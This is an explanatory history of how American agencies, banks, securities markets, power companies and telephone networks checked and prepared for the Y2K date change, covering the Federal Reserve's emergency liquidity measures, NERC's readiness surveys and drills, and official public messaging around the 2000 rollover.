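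The errors that Social Security found in its certified software show why the general rule made sense. An official quoted in Route Fifty's *Test of year 2000 puts administrators on the line* (1998) said that every new version had to go through certification testing again. Applying the rule equally to everything made less sense. Air Force staff spent days answering questions about low-priority systems that they could have replaced with pencil and paper, and one logistics group checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant.

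### Bank examinations

Banks could not just send a letter saying they were ready, because their regulators had the power to examine them. In 1996 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told their chief executives to finish their Y2K work by the end of 1998, according to InformIT. The Federal Reserve also had strict rules on testing software in advance, according to CFO.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that 95 per cent of banks, thrifts and credit unions had satisfactory government ratings by February 1999. The committee ranked financial services ahead of nearly every other industry in repairs and testing.

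A rating was better evidence than a supplier's letter, since the examiner did not sell the bank its software and could compare the bank with others. But a rating given in February could not cover changes the bank made to its systems later in the year. It is also hard to tell how much the examinations contributed to the banks' progress, because banks had large computing budgets and good reason to keep correct accounts.

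Health care faced less outside pressure, and the same Senate report cites a Gartner estimate that 64 per cent of hospitals, mostly smaller ones, had no plans to test their repairs. These hospitals could honestly say that they had fixed their systems with little evidence that the repairs worked.

### Self-reports and outside auditors

The US government's progress figures had a similar weakness. The OMB based its tiers on information from the agencies, and in 1998 the GAO found that nobody had consistently verified these reports and that some systems' reported status was wrong. The Senate Special Committee noticed that many agencies' schedules showed a steep improvement just before the OMB's deadlines. One would expect this pattern from agencies that were planning to meet a target on paper, though it does not prove that anyone was dishonest.

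Quality reviewers at the Customs Service checked managers' Y2K reports against test results for high-risk and randomly selected components. The GAO then checked the reported status of parts of three systems against the original documents. Neither found a discrepancy, but the GAO declined to certify the figures as a whole because it had not taken a statistical sample.

Outside checks were expensive. In the autumn of 1998, the Defense Department raised its Y2K cost estimate by $591 million to pay for more independent verification and end-to-end testing. The GAO issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on readiness, and its *Y2K Lessons Learned* says that agencies accepted nearly all of the GAO's recommendations. This is the GAO's assessment of its own work, but the errors that it and other reviewers found are stronger evidence of the value of outside checks than the number of reports.

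An audit could not guarantee a clean rollover either. Thomas was the final auditor of the Y2K programme at NATS, Britain's air traffic control service, but NATS's runway visibility systems still shut down on 1 January.

### How industries checked one another

In February 1999 the Senate committee complained that there were still very few overall assessments of any industry. It published its own assessments of seven sectors, including utilities, health care and finance, but had to rely heavily on industry surveys, a form of self-reporting that it compared to letting students grade their own tests.

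Businesses that depended on one another had a stronger reason to seek better evidence of readiness, and some could get it from their daily work. Visa found that about 10 per cent of card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. It first asked its member banks to stop issuing cards with an expiry year of 00, and later announced monthly charges for banks that had not fixed the problem. Visa could check a bank's claim to have fixed it, because faulty terminals rejected the cards.

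But this evidence covered only expiry dates, so it could not reveal the look-ahead fault that later hit HSBC's terminals.

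## Joint tests and emergency cash in banks and markets

Almost every financial contract depends on dates. A loan has a date when interest starts and a date when the borrower must repay it. A share trade has one date for the deal and a later one for the payment. The SEC gave the example of a securities firm whose faulty system could not process a payment in January 2000 for a trade made in December 1999.

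A failure like this could also hurt firms whose own systems work. Suppose a dealer expects $50 million from a customer on 3 January and has promised the same $50 million to a bank that day. If the customer's computer loses the payment, the dealer has to borrow the money at short notice or fail to pay the bank. The bank may then be unable to pay someone else.

Firms therefore tested their systems together before real money depended on them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also prepared to supply extra banknotes and loans in case the tests missed something or people panicked anyway.

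### The street-wide tests

The Securities Industry Association, a trade group for American brokerage firms, held its first joint test in July 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Securities Group's Year 2000 Tests Successful* lists 29 brokerage firms and 13 exchanges and clearing firms as participants, though later reports give 28 brokerage firms. Participants set their clocks forward and ran mock trades dated from 29 December 1999 to 3 January 2000. American share trades then settled three business days after the deal, so the test could follow a trade made on Wednesday 29 December through to payment on Monday 3 January, after the rollover.

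The association had also asked the Justice Department whether a programme for exchanging Y2K information would raise antitrust objections. Klein (1998), the head of the department's antitrust division, replied on 1 July, less than two weeks before the test began.

According to Computerworld's *Wall Street passes Y2K beta test*, the association said the firms had no Y2K problems, only minor glitches in setting up their systems for the test. WatersTechnology's *SIA Presents Results From Y2K Tests* lists trades sent to the wrong regional exchanges, mixed-up stock symbols and screens that still displayed 1999. The wrong year sounds like a date fault, though a tester who forgot to change a setting could also have caused it.

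The participants handled about half of Wall Street's trading volume. They included some of the largest firms in the industry, and all of them had to test their own systems before taking part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street Firms Invest in Testing Computers for ‘Millennium Bug’*. Their success was therefore weak evidence of how ready smaller firms that had started later were.

The second test was much larger, involving almost 400 organisations, including brokerage firms, mutual funds, exchanges and clearing firms. Over six weekends in March and April 1999, they simulated trading in shares, bonds, options, mutual funds, government securities and money market products on 29, 30 and 31 December and 3 January. The organisers compared the outcome with 259,654 expected results, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

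The SEC's preliminary figures showed that participants had achieved more than 97 per cent of the expected results, with only four actual Y2K errors. ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999) reported that Y2K problems had affected 0.02 per cent of the transactions, or about 52. Both reports can be right if the four errors each affected several transactions. In total, between 2 and 3 per cent of the results, or roughly 5,000 to 8,000, would then have been wrong, and Y2K would have caused no more than about one in a hundred of those failures.

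Some reports showed the year as 1900. The SEC later said that firms had quickly corrected the four errors. The firms had already repaired their systems, so the test could not show how many trades would have failed without the repairs.

Firms also had to check the prices and other market data they received from outside suppliers. In February 1999, 57 suppliers and users of this data held a trial run for an industry-wide test in May and found no significant problems, according to WatersTechnology's *No Major Problems At The SIA/FIF Y2K Beta Test*.

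After the tests, federal regulators barred financial institutions from installing new systems between September 1999 and April 2000, Matt Chapman recalled in Bloomberg Opinion. His company, which supplied systems to about 6,500 banks, could not sell its products during the freeze. He had expected a rush of orders afterwards, but banks kept the systems they had just paid to repair, and sales took years to recover.

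Supervisors in different countries had their own forum, the Joint Year 2000 Council, headed by Roger Ferguson of the Federal Reserve. In *An unexpected benefit from the Y2K IT scare*, Pack quotes a passage that calls the council's work a "windfall of emergency planning" for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chapman also says that methods developed for joint Y2K tests helped financial firms restart their systems after the attacks, often in new locations. Both accounts are recollections, and neither measures how much time the earlier work saved.

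### Why lenders were still nervous

A bank could be confident in its own repairs and still doubt those of its trading partners. In spring 1999, many firms planned to trade and lend less in the weeks around the rollover to protect themselves. This was sensible for each firm, but if enough of them did it, borrowers with working computers would be unable to borrow. Fisher (1999), who ran the New York Fed's market operations, called this danger a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *Money Market and the Century Date Change*. He thought human reactions were at least as likely as date errors to cause trouble.

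Fear of Y2K began to affect interest rates on lending between banks at the end of June 1999. *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006) examines LIBOR, the rates at which large banks offered to lend to one another. On 28 June, the six-month rate was 13.63 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above the three-month rate. Two days later, when a new six-month loan would come due around New Year, the gap was 28.25 basis points.

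The same thing happened to shorter loans as the date approached. On 29 September, the gap between three-month and one-month rates jumped from 12.88 to 67.88 basis points, because three-month loans now came due around New Year too. The gap between six-month and three-month rates also moved far more that day than it had at the end of September in any of the previous three years. Lenders were therefore worried about more than the usual year-end squeeze.

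### Extra banknotes

The Federal Reserve first had to ensure that banks would not run out of notes. It expected American households to withdraw an average of $500 each, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. That comes to about $50 billion for roughly 100 million households, and the Federal Reserve ordered about that much extra currency. The extra cash also made official messages meant to prevent bank runs more credible.

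The plan was cheap because the Federal Reserve would have needed most of the notes eventually. It would print them early and print fewer in 2000, according to Compliance Action's *More Cash, Anyone?* (1998). As a last resort, it could delay destroying worn notes. By 1 December 1999, banks were ordering unusually large amounts of currency, but Fisher had seen no unusual demand from consumers.

Large orders for notes also threatened to drain banks' reserves, the money they keep in accounts at the Federal Reserve and use to pay for notes. Banks normally held a total of $25 billion to $30 billion in these accounts around the end of a year, so they could not have bought $50 billion in notes without new reserves. Competition to borrow what was left would have pushed the overnight interest rate between banks far above the Federal Reserve's target.

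The New York Fed supplies reserves mainly through repurchase agreements, or repos. It buys securities from a dealer, who agrees to buy them back later at a slightly higher price, so a repo works like a secured loan. To prepare for the rollover, it extended the maximum length of repos from 60 to 90 days and began to accept mortgage-backed securities as collateral. By 1 December it had lent $37 billion in repos that would run past New Year.

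### A special lending facility for banks

Banks could also borrow directly from the Century Date Change Special Liquidity Facility, which the Federal Reserve approved in July 1999 and ran from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. Any financially sound bank, savings institution or credit union could borrow as much as its collateral allowed and keep the money until the facility closed. The facility accepted the same kinds of collateral as the Federal Reserve's ordinary emergency loans.

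The Federal Reserve's Y2K lending facility charged banks a penalty of 1.5 percentage points above the target rate for overnight loans between banks. According to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States*, a case study of the facility, about 70 per cent of the comments on the proposal asked for a smaller penalty. Some warned that banks would put off borrowing until they were in serious trouble. The Federal Reserve kept the penalty because it wanted banks to arrange private loans first.

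Ordinarily, a bank had to show that it could not borrow elsewhere before the Federal Reserve would lend to it, so asking for a loan was a sign of weakness. The special facility did not have this requirement, which removed one of the main reasons banks avoided emergency loans. In 2003, the Federal Reserve also dropped the requirement from its ordinary lending and charged a penalty rate instead.

Borrowing from the facility peaked at only $1.2 billion, on 30 December. On a few other days, large banks borrowed to take advantage of high overnight rates, which helped bring those rates down. On 14 occasions, an institution borrowed for more than ten days in a row. The Federal Reserve concluded that some sound institutions might not have had access to cheaper money elsewhere, so the facility was useful to them even without a crisis.

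### Options for securities dealers

The facility did not lend to securities dealers, and banks would not promise to pass the money on to them. Dealers borrow every day to pay for the bonds they hold. If they could not borrow at New Year, they might have to stop trading or default. The New York Fed therefore sold them options to borrow overnight at a fixed margin above the target rate.

The options covered three separate weeks between 23 December and 12 January. The New York Fed auctioned them to primary dealers, the firms it regularly trades with, which could also bid on behalf of customers. In each auction, all winners paid the lowest accepted price.

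Suppose a dealer bought options on $500 million for the week starting 30 December at the first auction, on 20 October, when the price was 10 basis points. Under the formula in the New York Fed's *Standby Financing Facility* (1999), the dealer multiplied the price by 7/360 of a year and then by the amount:

0.0010 × 7/360 × $500,000,000 = $9,722

On 30 December the target rate was 5.5 per cent, so the option let the dealer borrow at 7 per cent. If private lenders charged 12 per cent, the dealer would pay $166,667 to borrow $500 million from them for one night, compared with $97,222 from the New York Fed. At 20 per cent, the private loan would cost $277,778, while the New York Fed's would still cost $97,222. If private lenders charged 6 per cent, the dealer would borrow from them for $83,333 and leave the option unused.

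Even if the dealer used the option for just one night, the loan and the option together would cost $106,944, equivalent to an interest rate of 7.7 per cent. To borrow at the capped rate, the dealer still needed acceptable collateral and had to give notice by 10 a.m. For the week of the rollover, it could wait until 11.30 a.m. to give notice and pay 8 per cent.

Fisher compared the options to "flood insurance". The New York Fed set their cap just above the range of normal year-end rates. The options became useful when the overnight repo rate was 150 basis points above the target, and between May 1991 and October 1999 it had never been more than 145 above.

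Dealers wanted more of this insurance than the New York Fed had expected. The Fed had planned to offer $12 billion of options for the rollover week at the first auction, but raised the amount to $18 billion after early signs of interest (Krieger 1999, *Auction amounts for October 20 sale of options on repurchase transactions*). By 3 November it was selling $50 billion per auction, and the price had reached 16 basis points. It added two auctions to the planned five, and by the last one, on 1 December, the price had fallen to 2 basis points.

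The seven auctions raised about $6 million. The Yale Program on Financial Stability counts $481 billion in options sold across all three weeks, but the most dealers could have borrowed on any one day was $223 billion, during the rollover week. If many dealers had borrowed, the New York Fed would have had to withdraw the extra reserves or let the overnight rate fall below its target. No dealer used an option, because repo rates never came close to the cap.

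### Whether the options calmed the market

The options could have worked without anyone using them, because a dealer with guaranteed access to money had less reason to stop trading. Drossos and Hilton (2000), in *The Federal Reserve’s Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change*, report that the extra cost of borrowing over New Year, as implied by futures prices, fell substantially when the New York Fed published the auction details. It fell again after the early results and when the New York Fed added more auctions. Many dealers also told the New York Fed that the options had eased their fears. But Drossos and Hilton, who both worked there, say nobody can establish conclusively how much of the calm was due to the options.

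Sundaresan and Wang looked for an effect on the price of US government bonds. Investors usually accept a lower return on newly issued bonds because these are easier to sell than older ones. The difference in return, called a liquidity premium, tends to grow when investors fear running short of cash. If the options reduced this fear, the premium should have fallen.

To measure dealers' fear, Sundaresan and Wang calculated how much movement in interest rates the option prices implied. In most of the auctions, the implied movement for the rollover week was more than twice that for the week before. In the past, rates had been about 2.03 times as variable around the end of a quarter as during the rest of it. The ratio implied by the options was around 2.5 in three of the auctions, but only 1.7 in the last. This suggests that dealers at first feared an unusually bad New Year and later expected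 a milder one than normal, though Sundaresan and Wang do not regard it as solid evidence.

They then tried to explain the daily changes in the liquidity premium from January 1999 to January 2000. A model based on the supply of new bonds, the time until the next bond auction and the cost of short-term company borrowing explained about 37 per cent of the variation. Adding the fear implied by option prices raised this to about 66 per cent. Adding the strength of dealers' bids instead raised it to about 70 per cent. The link also held for five-year and ten-year notes separately, and over a longer period, from August 1998 to the end of 2000. *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2009), a peer-reviewed version, again concluded that the options had helped lower the premium.

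The link is weaker evidence of cause and effect than these percentages suggest. With only seven auctions, Sundaresan and Wang had to estimate the level of fear on the days between them, and assumed it was constant before the first and after the last. Anything else that calmed dealers between October and December, such as good news about Y2K repairs, could produce a similar pattern. The options probably helped, given the dealers' comments and the timing of the falls in borrowing costs, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

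The effect was also mostly limited to government bonds. Companies that borrowed without collateral still paid much more in December. For non-financial companies, the gap between the rates on one-month loans and short-term government debt rose from 32 basis points on 30 November to 116 on 27 December.

### Did the extra money push up share prices?

Critics have argued that the Federal Reserve's Y2K measures fed the sharp rise in technology shares in late 1999. The timing fits, since the Nasdaq share index soared on 21 December, when the Federal Reserve left its interest rate target at 5.5 per cent and surprised most economists by giving no hint of its next move, according to CNNfn's *Fed steady as Y2K looms* (1999). The overnight rate between banks was also slightly below the target around New Year. If the options made dealers less afraid of a cash shortage, they may also have made investors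 more willing to hold risky shares.

But the programmes made much less new money available to buy shares than their size suggests. The options led to no lending, and the special facility never lent more than $1.2 billion in a day. The New York Fed supplied far more through repos, but much of that replaced reserves that banks had spent on notes, and notes held in vaults were not being used to buy shares. Companies also faced higher borrowing costs in December, which is hard to reconcile with an abundance of cheap money.

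The critics have a better case if they blame the delay in raising interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised its target rate in June, August and November 1999, and again on 2 February 2000. If it would otherwise have acted on 21 December, concern about Y2K kept the target a quarter of a percentage point lower for six weeks. That difference seems too small and brief to explain much of the rise in share prices, unless investors also took the delay as a sign that the Federal Reserve would protect them from losses.

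## Electricity and telephone networks

Banks could not trade or pay out cash without electricity and telephones, and power and telephone companies also depended on each other. Telephone exchanges ran on electricity, and grid operators used telephone lines to monitor and control distant equipment. About a third of the controls in the American power system relied on the public telephone network.

This mutual dependence would have mattered most after a blackout. Many power stations need electricity from outside to restart, so operators restore a dead grid in stages and have to talk to one another throughout. If the blackout outlasted the telephone exchanges' backup power, the operators could lose the telephone lines they needed to restore electricity. The batteries that powered substations' controls and communications equipment lasted only several hours.

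Grid operators also have little time to react. They have to balance supply and demand continuously, and the GAO warned that a disturbance could spread rapidly through the system. Relays limit the damage by automatically isolating the part in trouble. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for power companies, warned that with the newer digital relays, every relay of one model might fail at once (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Senate Hearing 106-44*, 1999).

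### A voluntary programme for power companies

In May 1998 the Department of Energy asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to find out whether the power industry would be ready. NERC was a voluntary, non-profit organisation that set operating standards for the grids of the United States and Canada. The department wanted a first assessment by September and an assurance of readiness by July 1999.

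From July 1998, NERC sent a monthly questionnaire to organisations that ran power stations and main transmission lines. Trade associations surveyed local distributors. By the end of November, 194 of the 198 organisations on NERC's list and 2,821 of the 2,888 distributors had taken part.

NERC published the names of the companies that replied to its survey and planned to name those that did not take part, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest*. It promised not to link companies to their answers, which made it easier for a company to admit that it was late, but customers could not use the survey to check their own supplier.

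Companies were supposed to finish repairs and testing by 31 May 1999 and have all mission-critical equipment ready by 30 June. NERC defined "ready" as suitable for use in 2000, so a power station could qualify even if one of its logs printed the wrong year. If a company had no written plan, missed two monthly reports or expected to finish late without a good reason, NERC would notify the company's chief executive.

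The industry was behind schedule at first. On average, companies had finished 28 per cent of their repairs and testing by August 1998 and 44 per cent by November, a rate of about five percentage points a month. They needed a rate of about nine points a month to finish by the end of May. The GAO reported in April 1999 that 46 per cent of the organisations running power stations and transmission lines expected to miss the June target, including 16 per cent that would not be ready until the last three months of the year.

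NERC telephoned most of the late companies and found that nearly all had only a few items left to finish. Some would have had to pay much more to take a generating unit out of service before its planned maintenance in the autumn. Others had included equipment that was not needed to keep the power on.

The GAO had not checked the survey answers itself. It urged the Department of Energy to press the late companies to work faster and to encourage state regulators to make each company publish its Y2K status. The department generally agreed, but said it would probably not press companies that had little work left.

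In August, NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999) reported that more than 99 per cent of critical elements were ready. NERC's final quarterly report listed 251 organisations that met its criteria, some with limited exceptions.

John Koskinen, the head of the President's Council, defended these self-reported figures in testimony to the House of Representatives in November. He said that government agencies had audited some of the power industry's reports and found no major discrepancies. He also rejected the comparison with students grading their own tests, because students would have given themselves full marks long before, while many companies had admitted that they were behind. His testimony appears in *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999), from the State Department's International Information Programs office. The admissions make the early figures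 more believable, but they provide less support for the August figures, because by then nearly every company was reporting success and the audits covered only some of them.

### Faults in controls and faults in records

Most of the faults that power companies had found by November 1998 affected dates in records and displays. The main findings in NERC's report, which the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works printed, were these:

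| Equipment | Faults found | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Power station control systems | A few unrepaired systems locked up | The generating unit might have shut down |
| Emissions monitors | Errors in handling data | None on the unit's output |
| Control-centre computers | Wrong dates in logs and displays | No major problem |
| Relays and substation controls | Two-digit years in logs; some missed leap years | No interruption of supply |
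| Fault recorders | Date errors | Harder to trace the cause of a disturbance |

NERC worried most about the item in the first row. In a modern power station, one digital system could control the fuel, steam and turbines. The manufacturers had most of the expertise, and some of them were short of staff. NERC reported "a few instances" in which a lock-up might have shut down an unrepaired unit, but it did not say how many units used the same system.

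Companies also tested more than 40 generating units while they were producing power. Engineers set as many of a unit's clocks as possible to a critical date at once. None of the fully repaired units shut down because of a Y2K fault, and some companies left the clocks set ahead. NERC began to doubt that these tests were worth the elaborate preparation, because units whose components had passed separate tests had no further problems when the components were tested together.

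Local distributors could own thousands of copies of the same device, so they had to decide whether to test every one. NERC recommended doing so if the failure of a single copy could cut off customers. For other devices, it thought testing a statistical sample or relying on the manufacturer's certificate might be enough.

In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought a long national blackout was unlikely but expected some local systems to fail. It worried most about roughly 1,000 small rural utilities that might not be able to afford repairs. But these utilities had less to repair, because distribution networks mostly used electromechanical equipment with no date function, and two-thirds of rural distribution cooperatives had not invested significantly in computerised control systems. In a December 1998 survey, the cooperatives said they had finished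 80 per cent of their repairs and testing, well ahead of the companies that ran the main grid.

### Practising without telephones

NERC's first national drill, on 8–9 April 1999, simulated a partial loss of telephone and data links. Power companies sent staff to important sites and had them report by radio, satellite telephone and other backup systems. The companies ran the grid as usual during the drill. In an earlier drill by PJM, which runs a regional grid, some operators had trouble reporting even when the satellite telephones worked, because they did not know which screen held the data they had to read out or how to describe which way power was flowing.

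The Ohio-based utility American Electric Power reported that about 200 major utilities took part in April (AEP, 1999). In *Testing backup communication systems between operators*, a message to a mailing list for internet engineers, Donelan (1999) counted 2,000 utility staff and 22 regional security coordinators, who oversaw the grid in their areas.

NERC called the drill a success, but Donelan's summary lists many problems. Some emergency telephone numbers were wrong, and some radios could not cover their areas until engineers moved the antennas. Staff had received little training on newly installed equipment. So many people used the backup channels that NERC saw a need for rules on whose messages went first. Some transmissions were noisy, and a small number of systems did not work at all. None of these problems was a date fault, so the companies could have fixed all their code without finding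 them.

The second drill, on the night of 8–9 September, was a dress rehearsal for New Year's Eve. Companies across the country simulated a failure of their main communications and kept staff on standby from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., according to Kentucky Living's *Passing the Y2K Test*. The Y2K manager of a Kentucky power cooperative called it "a pretty boring night", but AEP found minor communications problems, which it planned to fix before the rollover.

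### Extra power stations and lighter transfers

NERC also planned to run the grid more cautiously than usual over New Year. It suggested keeping all available transmission lines in service, starting extra generating units, including older ones with analogue controls, and posting more staff at control centres, power stations and important substations.

The plan also suggested sending less power between regions. If a region imports 2,000 megawatts over a line that fails, it has to replace all of that power at once or cut off customers. If it had already reduced its imports to 500 megawatts, it would have to replace only 500. To import less, the region has to run more of its own power stations, even if they are more expensive.

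Running extra generating units could cause trouble too, because demand on a New Year's Eve before a long weekend was typically only 40 to 50 per cent of the system's peak. Suppose an operator needs 2,200 megawatts and has ten units, each of which can produce between 200 and 500. Five units can meet demand, but if one fails, the other four can produce only 2,000. Running all ten at 220 megawatts leaves a large reserve. But if several factories close and demand falls to 1,800, the ten units can't produce less than 2,000. Voltage and frequency will then rise unless the operator quickly shuts a unit down.

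NERC therefore wanted customers to avoid unusual steps, such as closing a factory that normally ran through the holiday. Some chemical plants had good reason to close, because a power cut during production could be dangerous. Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board told senators that these plants should discuss their plans with their power companies first.

### Separate checks on nuclear plants

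The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could inspect nuclear plants as well as ask their owners for reports. It audited the Y2K programmes of 12 plants of different ages, designs and locations, and its resident inspectors reviewed the work at every power reactor site. In February 1999 it told the Senate that it had found no Y2K problem affecting the safety functions of plant equipment. Most plants had analogue protection systems, which the date change could not affect.

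This was better evidence than an anonymous survey, but it did not mean all the work was finished. In late 1998, 20 of the 66 nuclear sites expected to complete some repairs after June 1999. Most of these sites had only one or two such repairs, and many owners were waiting for a planned autumn shutdown.

The NRC also had to avoid making a power shortage worse. Nuclear plants made up about 14 per cent of American utilities' generating capacity, so closing several for minor breaches of the rules could have weakened the grid when their power was needed. In an exercise before the rollover, the NRC practised responding to a plant that had a Y2K problem and asked to keep running to support the grid. The agency would consider such a request only if safety was not at issue.

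### What planners knew about the telephone companies

Power companies could test their own communications equipment but had much less opportunity to test the public telephone network. A large power company might use 40 to 50 telephone companies, and North America had more than 1,400. Telephone companies usually could not lend live circuits for testing, so most joint tests had to take place in laboratories. NERC planned to run a few demonstration tests and share the results with both industries.

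The telephone industry had its own coordinating body, the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council, which advised the Federal Communications Commission. It was the industry's partner in the telecommunications working group that the President's Council set up.

Telephone companies also had to test whether their repaired networks worked together, because a call can pass through several companies' equipment. The Senate Special Committee found the first of these interoperability tests encouraging. In February 1999 it reported that companies had tested more than 80 per cent of public network systems and considered them ready. It expected 99 per cent of telephone lines to be ready by the autumn.

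In November, Koskinen said that the carriers serving more than 90 per cent of the public were all ready. This was good news for most callers, but it gave little information about small carriers. If 20 large companies served 90 per cent of customers, his statement could have been true even if none of the other 1,400 was ready.

The Senate committee later admitted that planners knew even less about foreign networks. According to its final report, telephone companies in Nigeria that were not ready were deliberately disconnected. Disconnection could keep faults from spreading to other networks, but it also cut off those companies' customers.

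### Results at the rollover

The United States had no major loss of power or telephone service at the rollover. Several North American power companies had minor trouble synchronising the clocks in their control-centre computers. Seven nuclear plants had small faults in systems unrelated to safety, and engineers fixed them quickly. In Tennessee, the Knoxville Utilities Board printed hundreds of bills with payment dates in January 1900 or January 2099.

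The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also lists a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada, and a loss of long-distance calling in much of central Montana that lasted about three hours. The committee had not established that Y2K caused either failure. Power lines and telephone equipment also fail on ordinary days, so anyone collecting faults that weekend would have found some even without Y2K.

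Testing and upgrading systems caused some telephone failures. The 911 emergency system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during Y2K tests on 29 December. A system upgrade disrupted 911 calls in the Minneapolis area for several hours on 30 January.

The foreign reports include more faults in controls. A control system malfunctioned in the central control room of Lenergo, a Russian power company, and operators at a power station in Kazakhstan had to run equipment by hand. In Pakistan, transmission failures spread across lines in four areas. Telephone switches failed in two parts of Russia, and southern Australia had telephone outages. The causes of these failures are also unconfirmed, but the Russian and Kazakh cases are a reason not to assume date faults could affect only logs and displays.

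Fear of blackouts was reasonable at first, when nobody knew which parts of the grid used the year. By the end of 1998, tests had made a long national blackout look very unlikely, because most relays and local equipment either had no date or could keep working with the wrong one. The lock-ups in power station controls were a more serious concern. A grid can normally survive the loss of one generating unit, but if many stations had used the same unrepaired control system, they might have shut down together at midnight.

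## Public messaging and monitoring at the date change

By autumn 1999, officials had good evidence that electricity and telephones would keep working. But banks and supermarkets could still run short if enough people feared a shortage and withdrew cash or stocked up in the same week.

### From alarm to reassurance

At first, officials had needed some public alarm. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained that company boards still saw Y2K as a technical matter that did not need executives' attention. Reassurance would have given those boards another reason to wait. But households heard the same warnings and had very little to repair. They could instead withdraw their savings and stock up on supplies, which is harmless if a few people do it but can empty the shops if everyone does.

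John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, told the House of Representatives in January 1999 that public overreaction was in some ways the greatest challenge. He repeated this in November testimony, published by International Information Programs, but added that he did not want complacency either. His approach was to publish as much as possible about readiness, "the good and the bad".

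The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion gradually turned its attention from industries to households. Its first national campaign, in July 1998, began with the electricity industry. In January 1999 it opened a free telephone line for consumers, which received more than 100,000 calls by mid-April, according to press releases listed by the council. It also held public meetings around the country called Community Conversations. Koskinen thought local information was the most useful, because people could not learn about their own hospital or water company from a national figure.

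In November the council published a booklet, *Y2K and You*, and a checklist. It advised people to have at least three days' food and water, keep copies of important records, and ask manufacturers about their home electronics. Koskinen expected any disruption to be short, like the effects of a storm. He also asked people to prepare early. If a supermarket feeds 1,000 people and 400 of them want a three-day reserve, buying it gradually over six weeks would raise daily food sales by about 3 per cent, while buying it all on 30 December would more than double that day's sales.

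As the date change approached, the official message was mostly reassuring. Koskinen said the basic national infrastructure was ready, although some systems would fail. According to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*, President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns" but still worried about some small businesses, schools, hospitals and developing countries.

Officials also had to deny rumours, including one that nuclear weapons would launch themselves. Koskinen explained that a launch required human action, but admitted he was concerned about Russia's early-warning systems. He said Russia had agreed to share a monitoring centre in Colorado with the United States. These details probably made the denial easier to believe. The International Y2K Cooperation Center later concluded that bland assurances had not worked and rumours had spread wherever governments published too little.

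### The leaked Navy survey

In August 1999, Jim Lord, who wrote about Y2K, accused officials of hiding bad news. He had obtained a survey of the utilities near US Navy and Marine Corps bases. In *Cities At Risk From The Year 2000 Computer Crisis*, he listed American cities where he said the Navy expected electricity, water, gas or sewer services to fail partly or completely. He complained that the Navy was "saying nothing".

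Koskinen confirmed that the document was genuine, but told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that its worst forecasts were marked interim or partial because the Navy's planners assumed a utility would fail until they had information about it. At a hastily called news conference, Rear Admiral Louis Smith said he did not think there was a problem with utilities. The Navy had not verified that every community near its bases was ready, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Denies It Expects Extensive Y2K Utility Failures*.

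The Navy's assumption made sense for a commander deciding whether to buy fuel for a generator, but it was misleading as a forecast for a city, and Lord's readers could easily read it that way. If the Navy had published the survey itself and explained the assumption, people would have found it much harder to accuse the Navy of a cover-up.

### What people planned and what they did

Americans became less worried about their banks during 1999, but more of them planned to store food. Between December 1998 and December 1999, the share who told Gallup they would withdraw a large amount of cash fell from 31 to 21 per cent, and the share who planned to withdraw all their money fell from 16 to 6 per cent. The share who planned to stockpile food and water rose from 26 to 42 per cent over the same period.

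Some of the 42 per cent may have been following the council's advice to keep three days' supplies, so the rise in stockpiling does not necessarily mean that people had become more afraid. A more serious worry was that people would hoard because they expected others to. The Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999) describes a survey of 515 people in the Chicago area. Forty per cent wanted to stock bottled water, and 36 per cent wanted to withdraw extra cash. Many expected no computer problems but wanted to be prepared in case their neighbours emptied the shops.

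The share of bank customers who said they would definitely or probably take out extra cash also fell, from 62 per cent in March 1999 to 39 per cent in October, according to the Federal Reserve's *Gallup poll reports public confidence in banking Y2K readiness* (1999). Most of those still planning to do so expected to take less than $500. Gallup interviewed 2,653 adults for the March survey, which it reported in *Y2K and the Banking Industry* (1999).

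Polls could exaggerate people's plans for Y2K by suggesting precautions to them. When Gallup asked an open question about precautions, about 14 per cent of people mentioned having extra cash. When it asked specifically about withdrawing a large amount, 25 per cent said they would. The difference was much greater for bank records. Only 8 per cent mentioned getting written confirmation of their balances unprompted, but 51 per cent said they would when asked about it.

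In a CBS News poll taken after the rollover, about a quarter of Americans said they had stocked up on food or water, and 61 per cent said they had done nothing to prepare. The share who stocked up was well below the 42 per cent who had said in another poll that they planned to, although the two polls may have asked different questions. On New Year's Eve, Koskinen had heard scattered reports of people buying more than usual, especially water, but had not confirmed any shortages.

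Some people did prepare on a larger scale. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that American food and drug sales were well above normal at the end of the year and that wholesalers built up unusually large stocks. It also reported that at least one bank, which it did not name, ran out of cash and closed for a day. This may have been the rural bank in the Philippines that, according to the Senate committee's final report, declared a holiday to limit "massive cash withdrawals". American banks had ordered extra notes and had no comparable trouble.

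### The centres that watched the rollover

The US government's Information Coordination Center began 24-hour monitoring on 28 December. The center cost $50 million and had 175 to 200 staff, including many senior officials from federal agencies. Its job was to collect reports and give everyone the same account of what was happening. It could not make decisions for the agencies.

The reports arrived by several routes. Electricity companies reported to their industry's centre, which passed the information to the Department of Energy for analysis before it went to the coordination centre. Banks, airlines, oil companies, drug companies and retailers had similar arrangements, many of them new. Reports on other countries came from embassies, the military, intelligence agencies and national Y2K coordinators.

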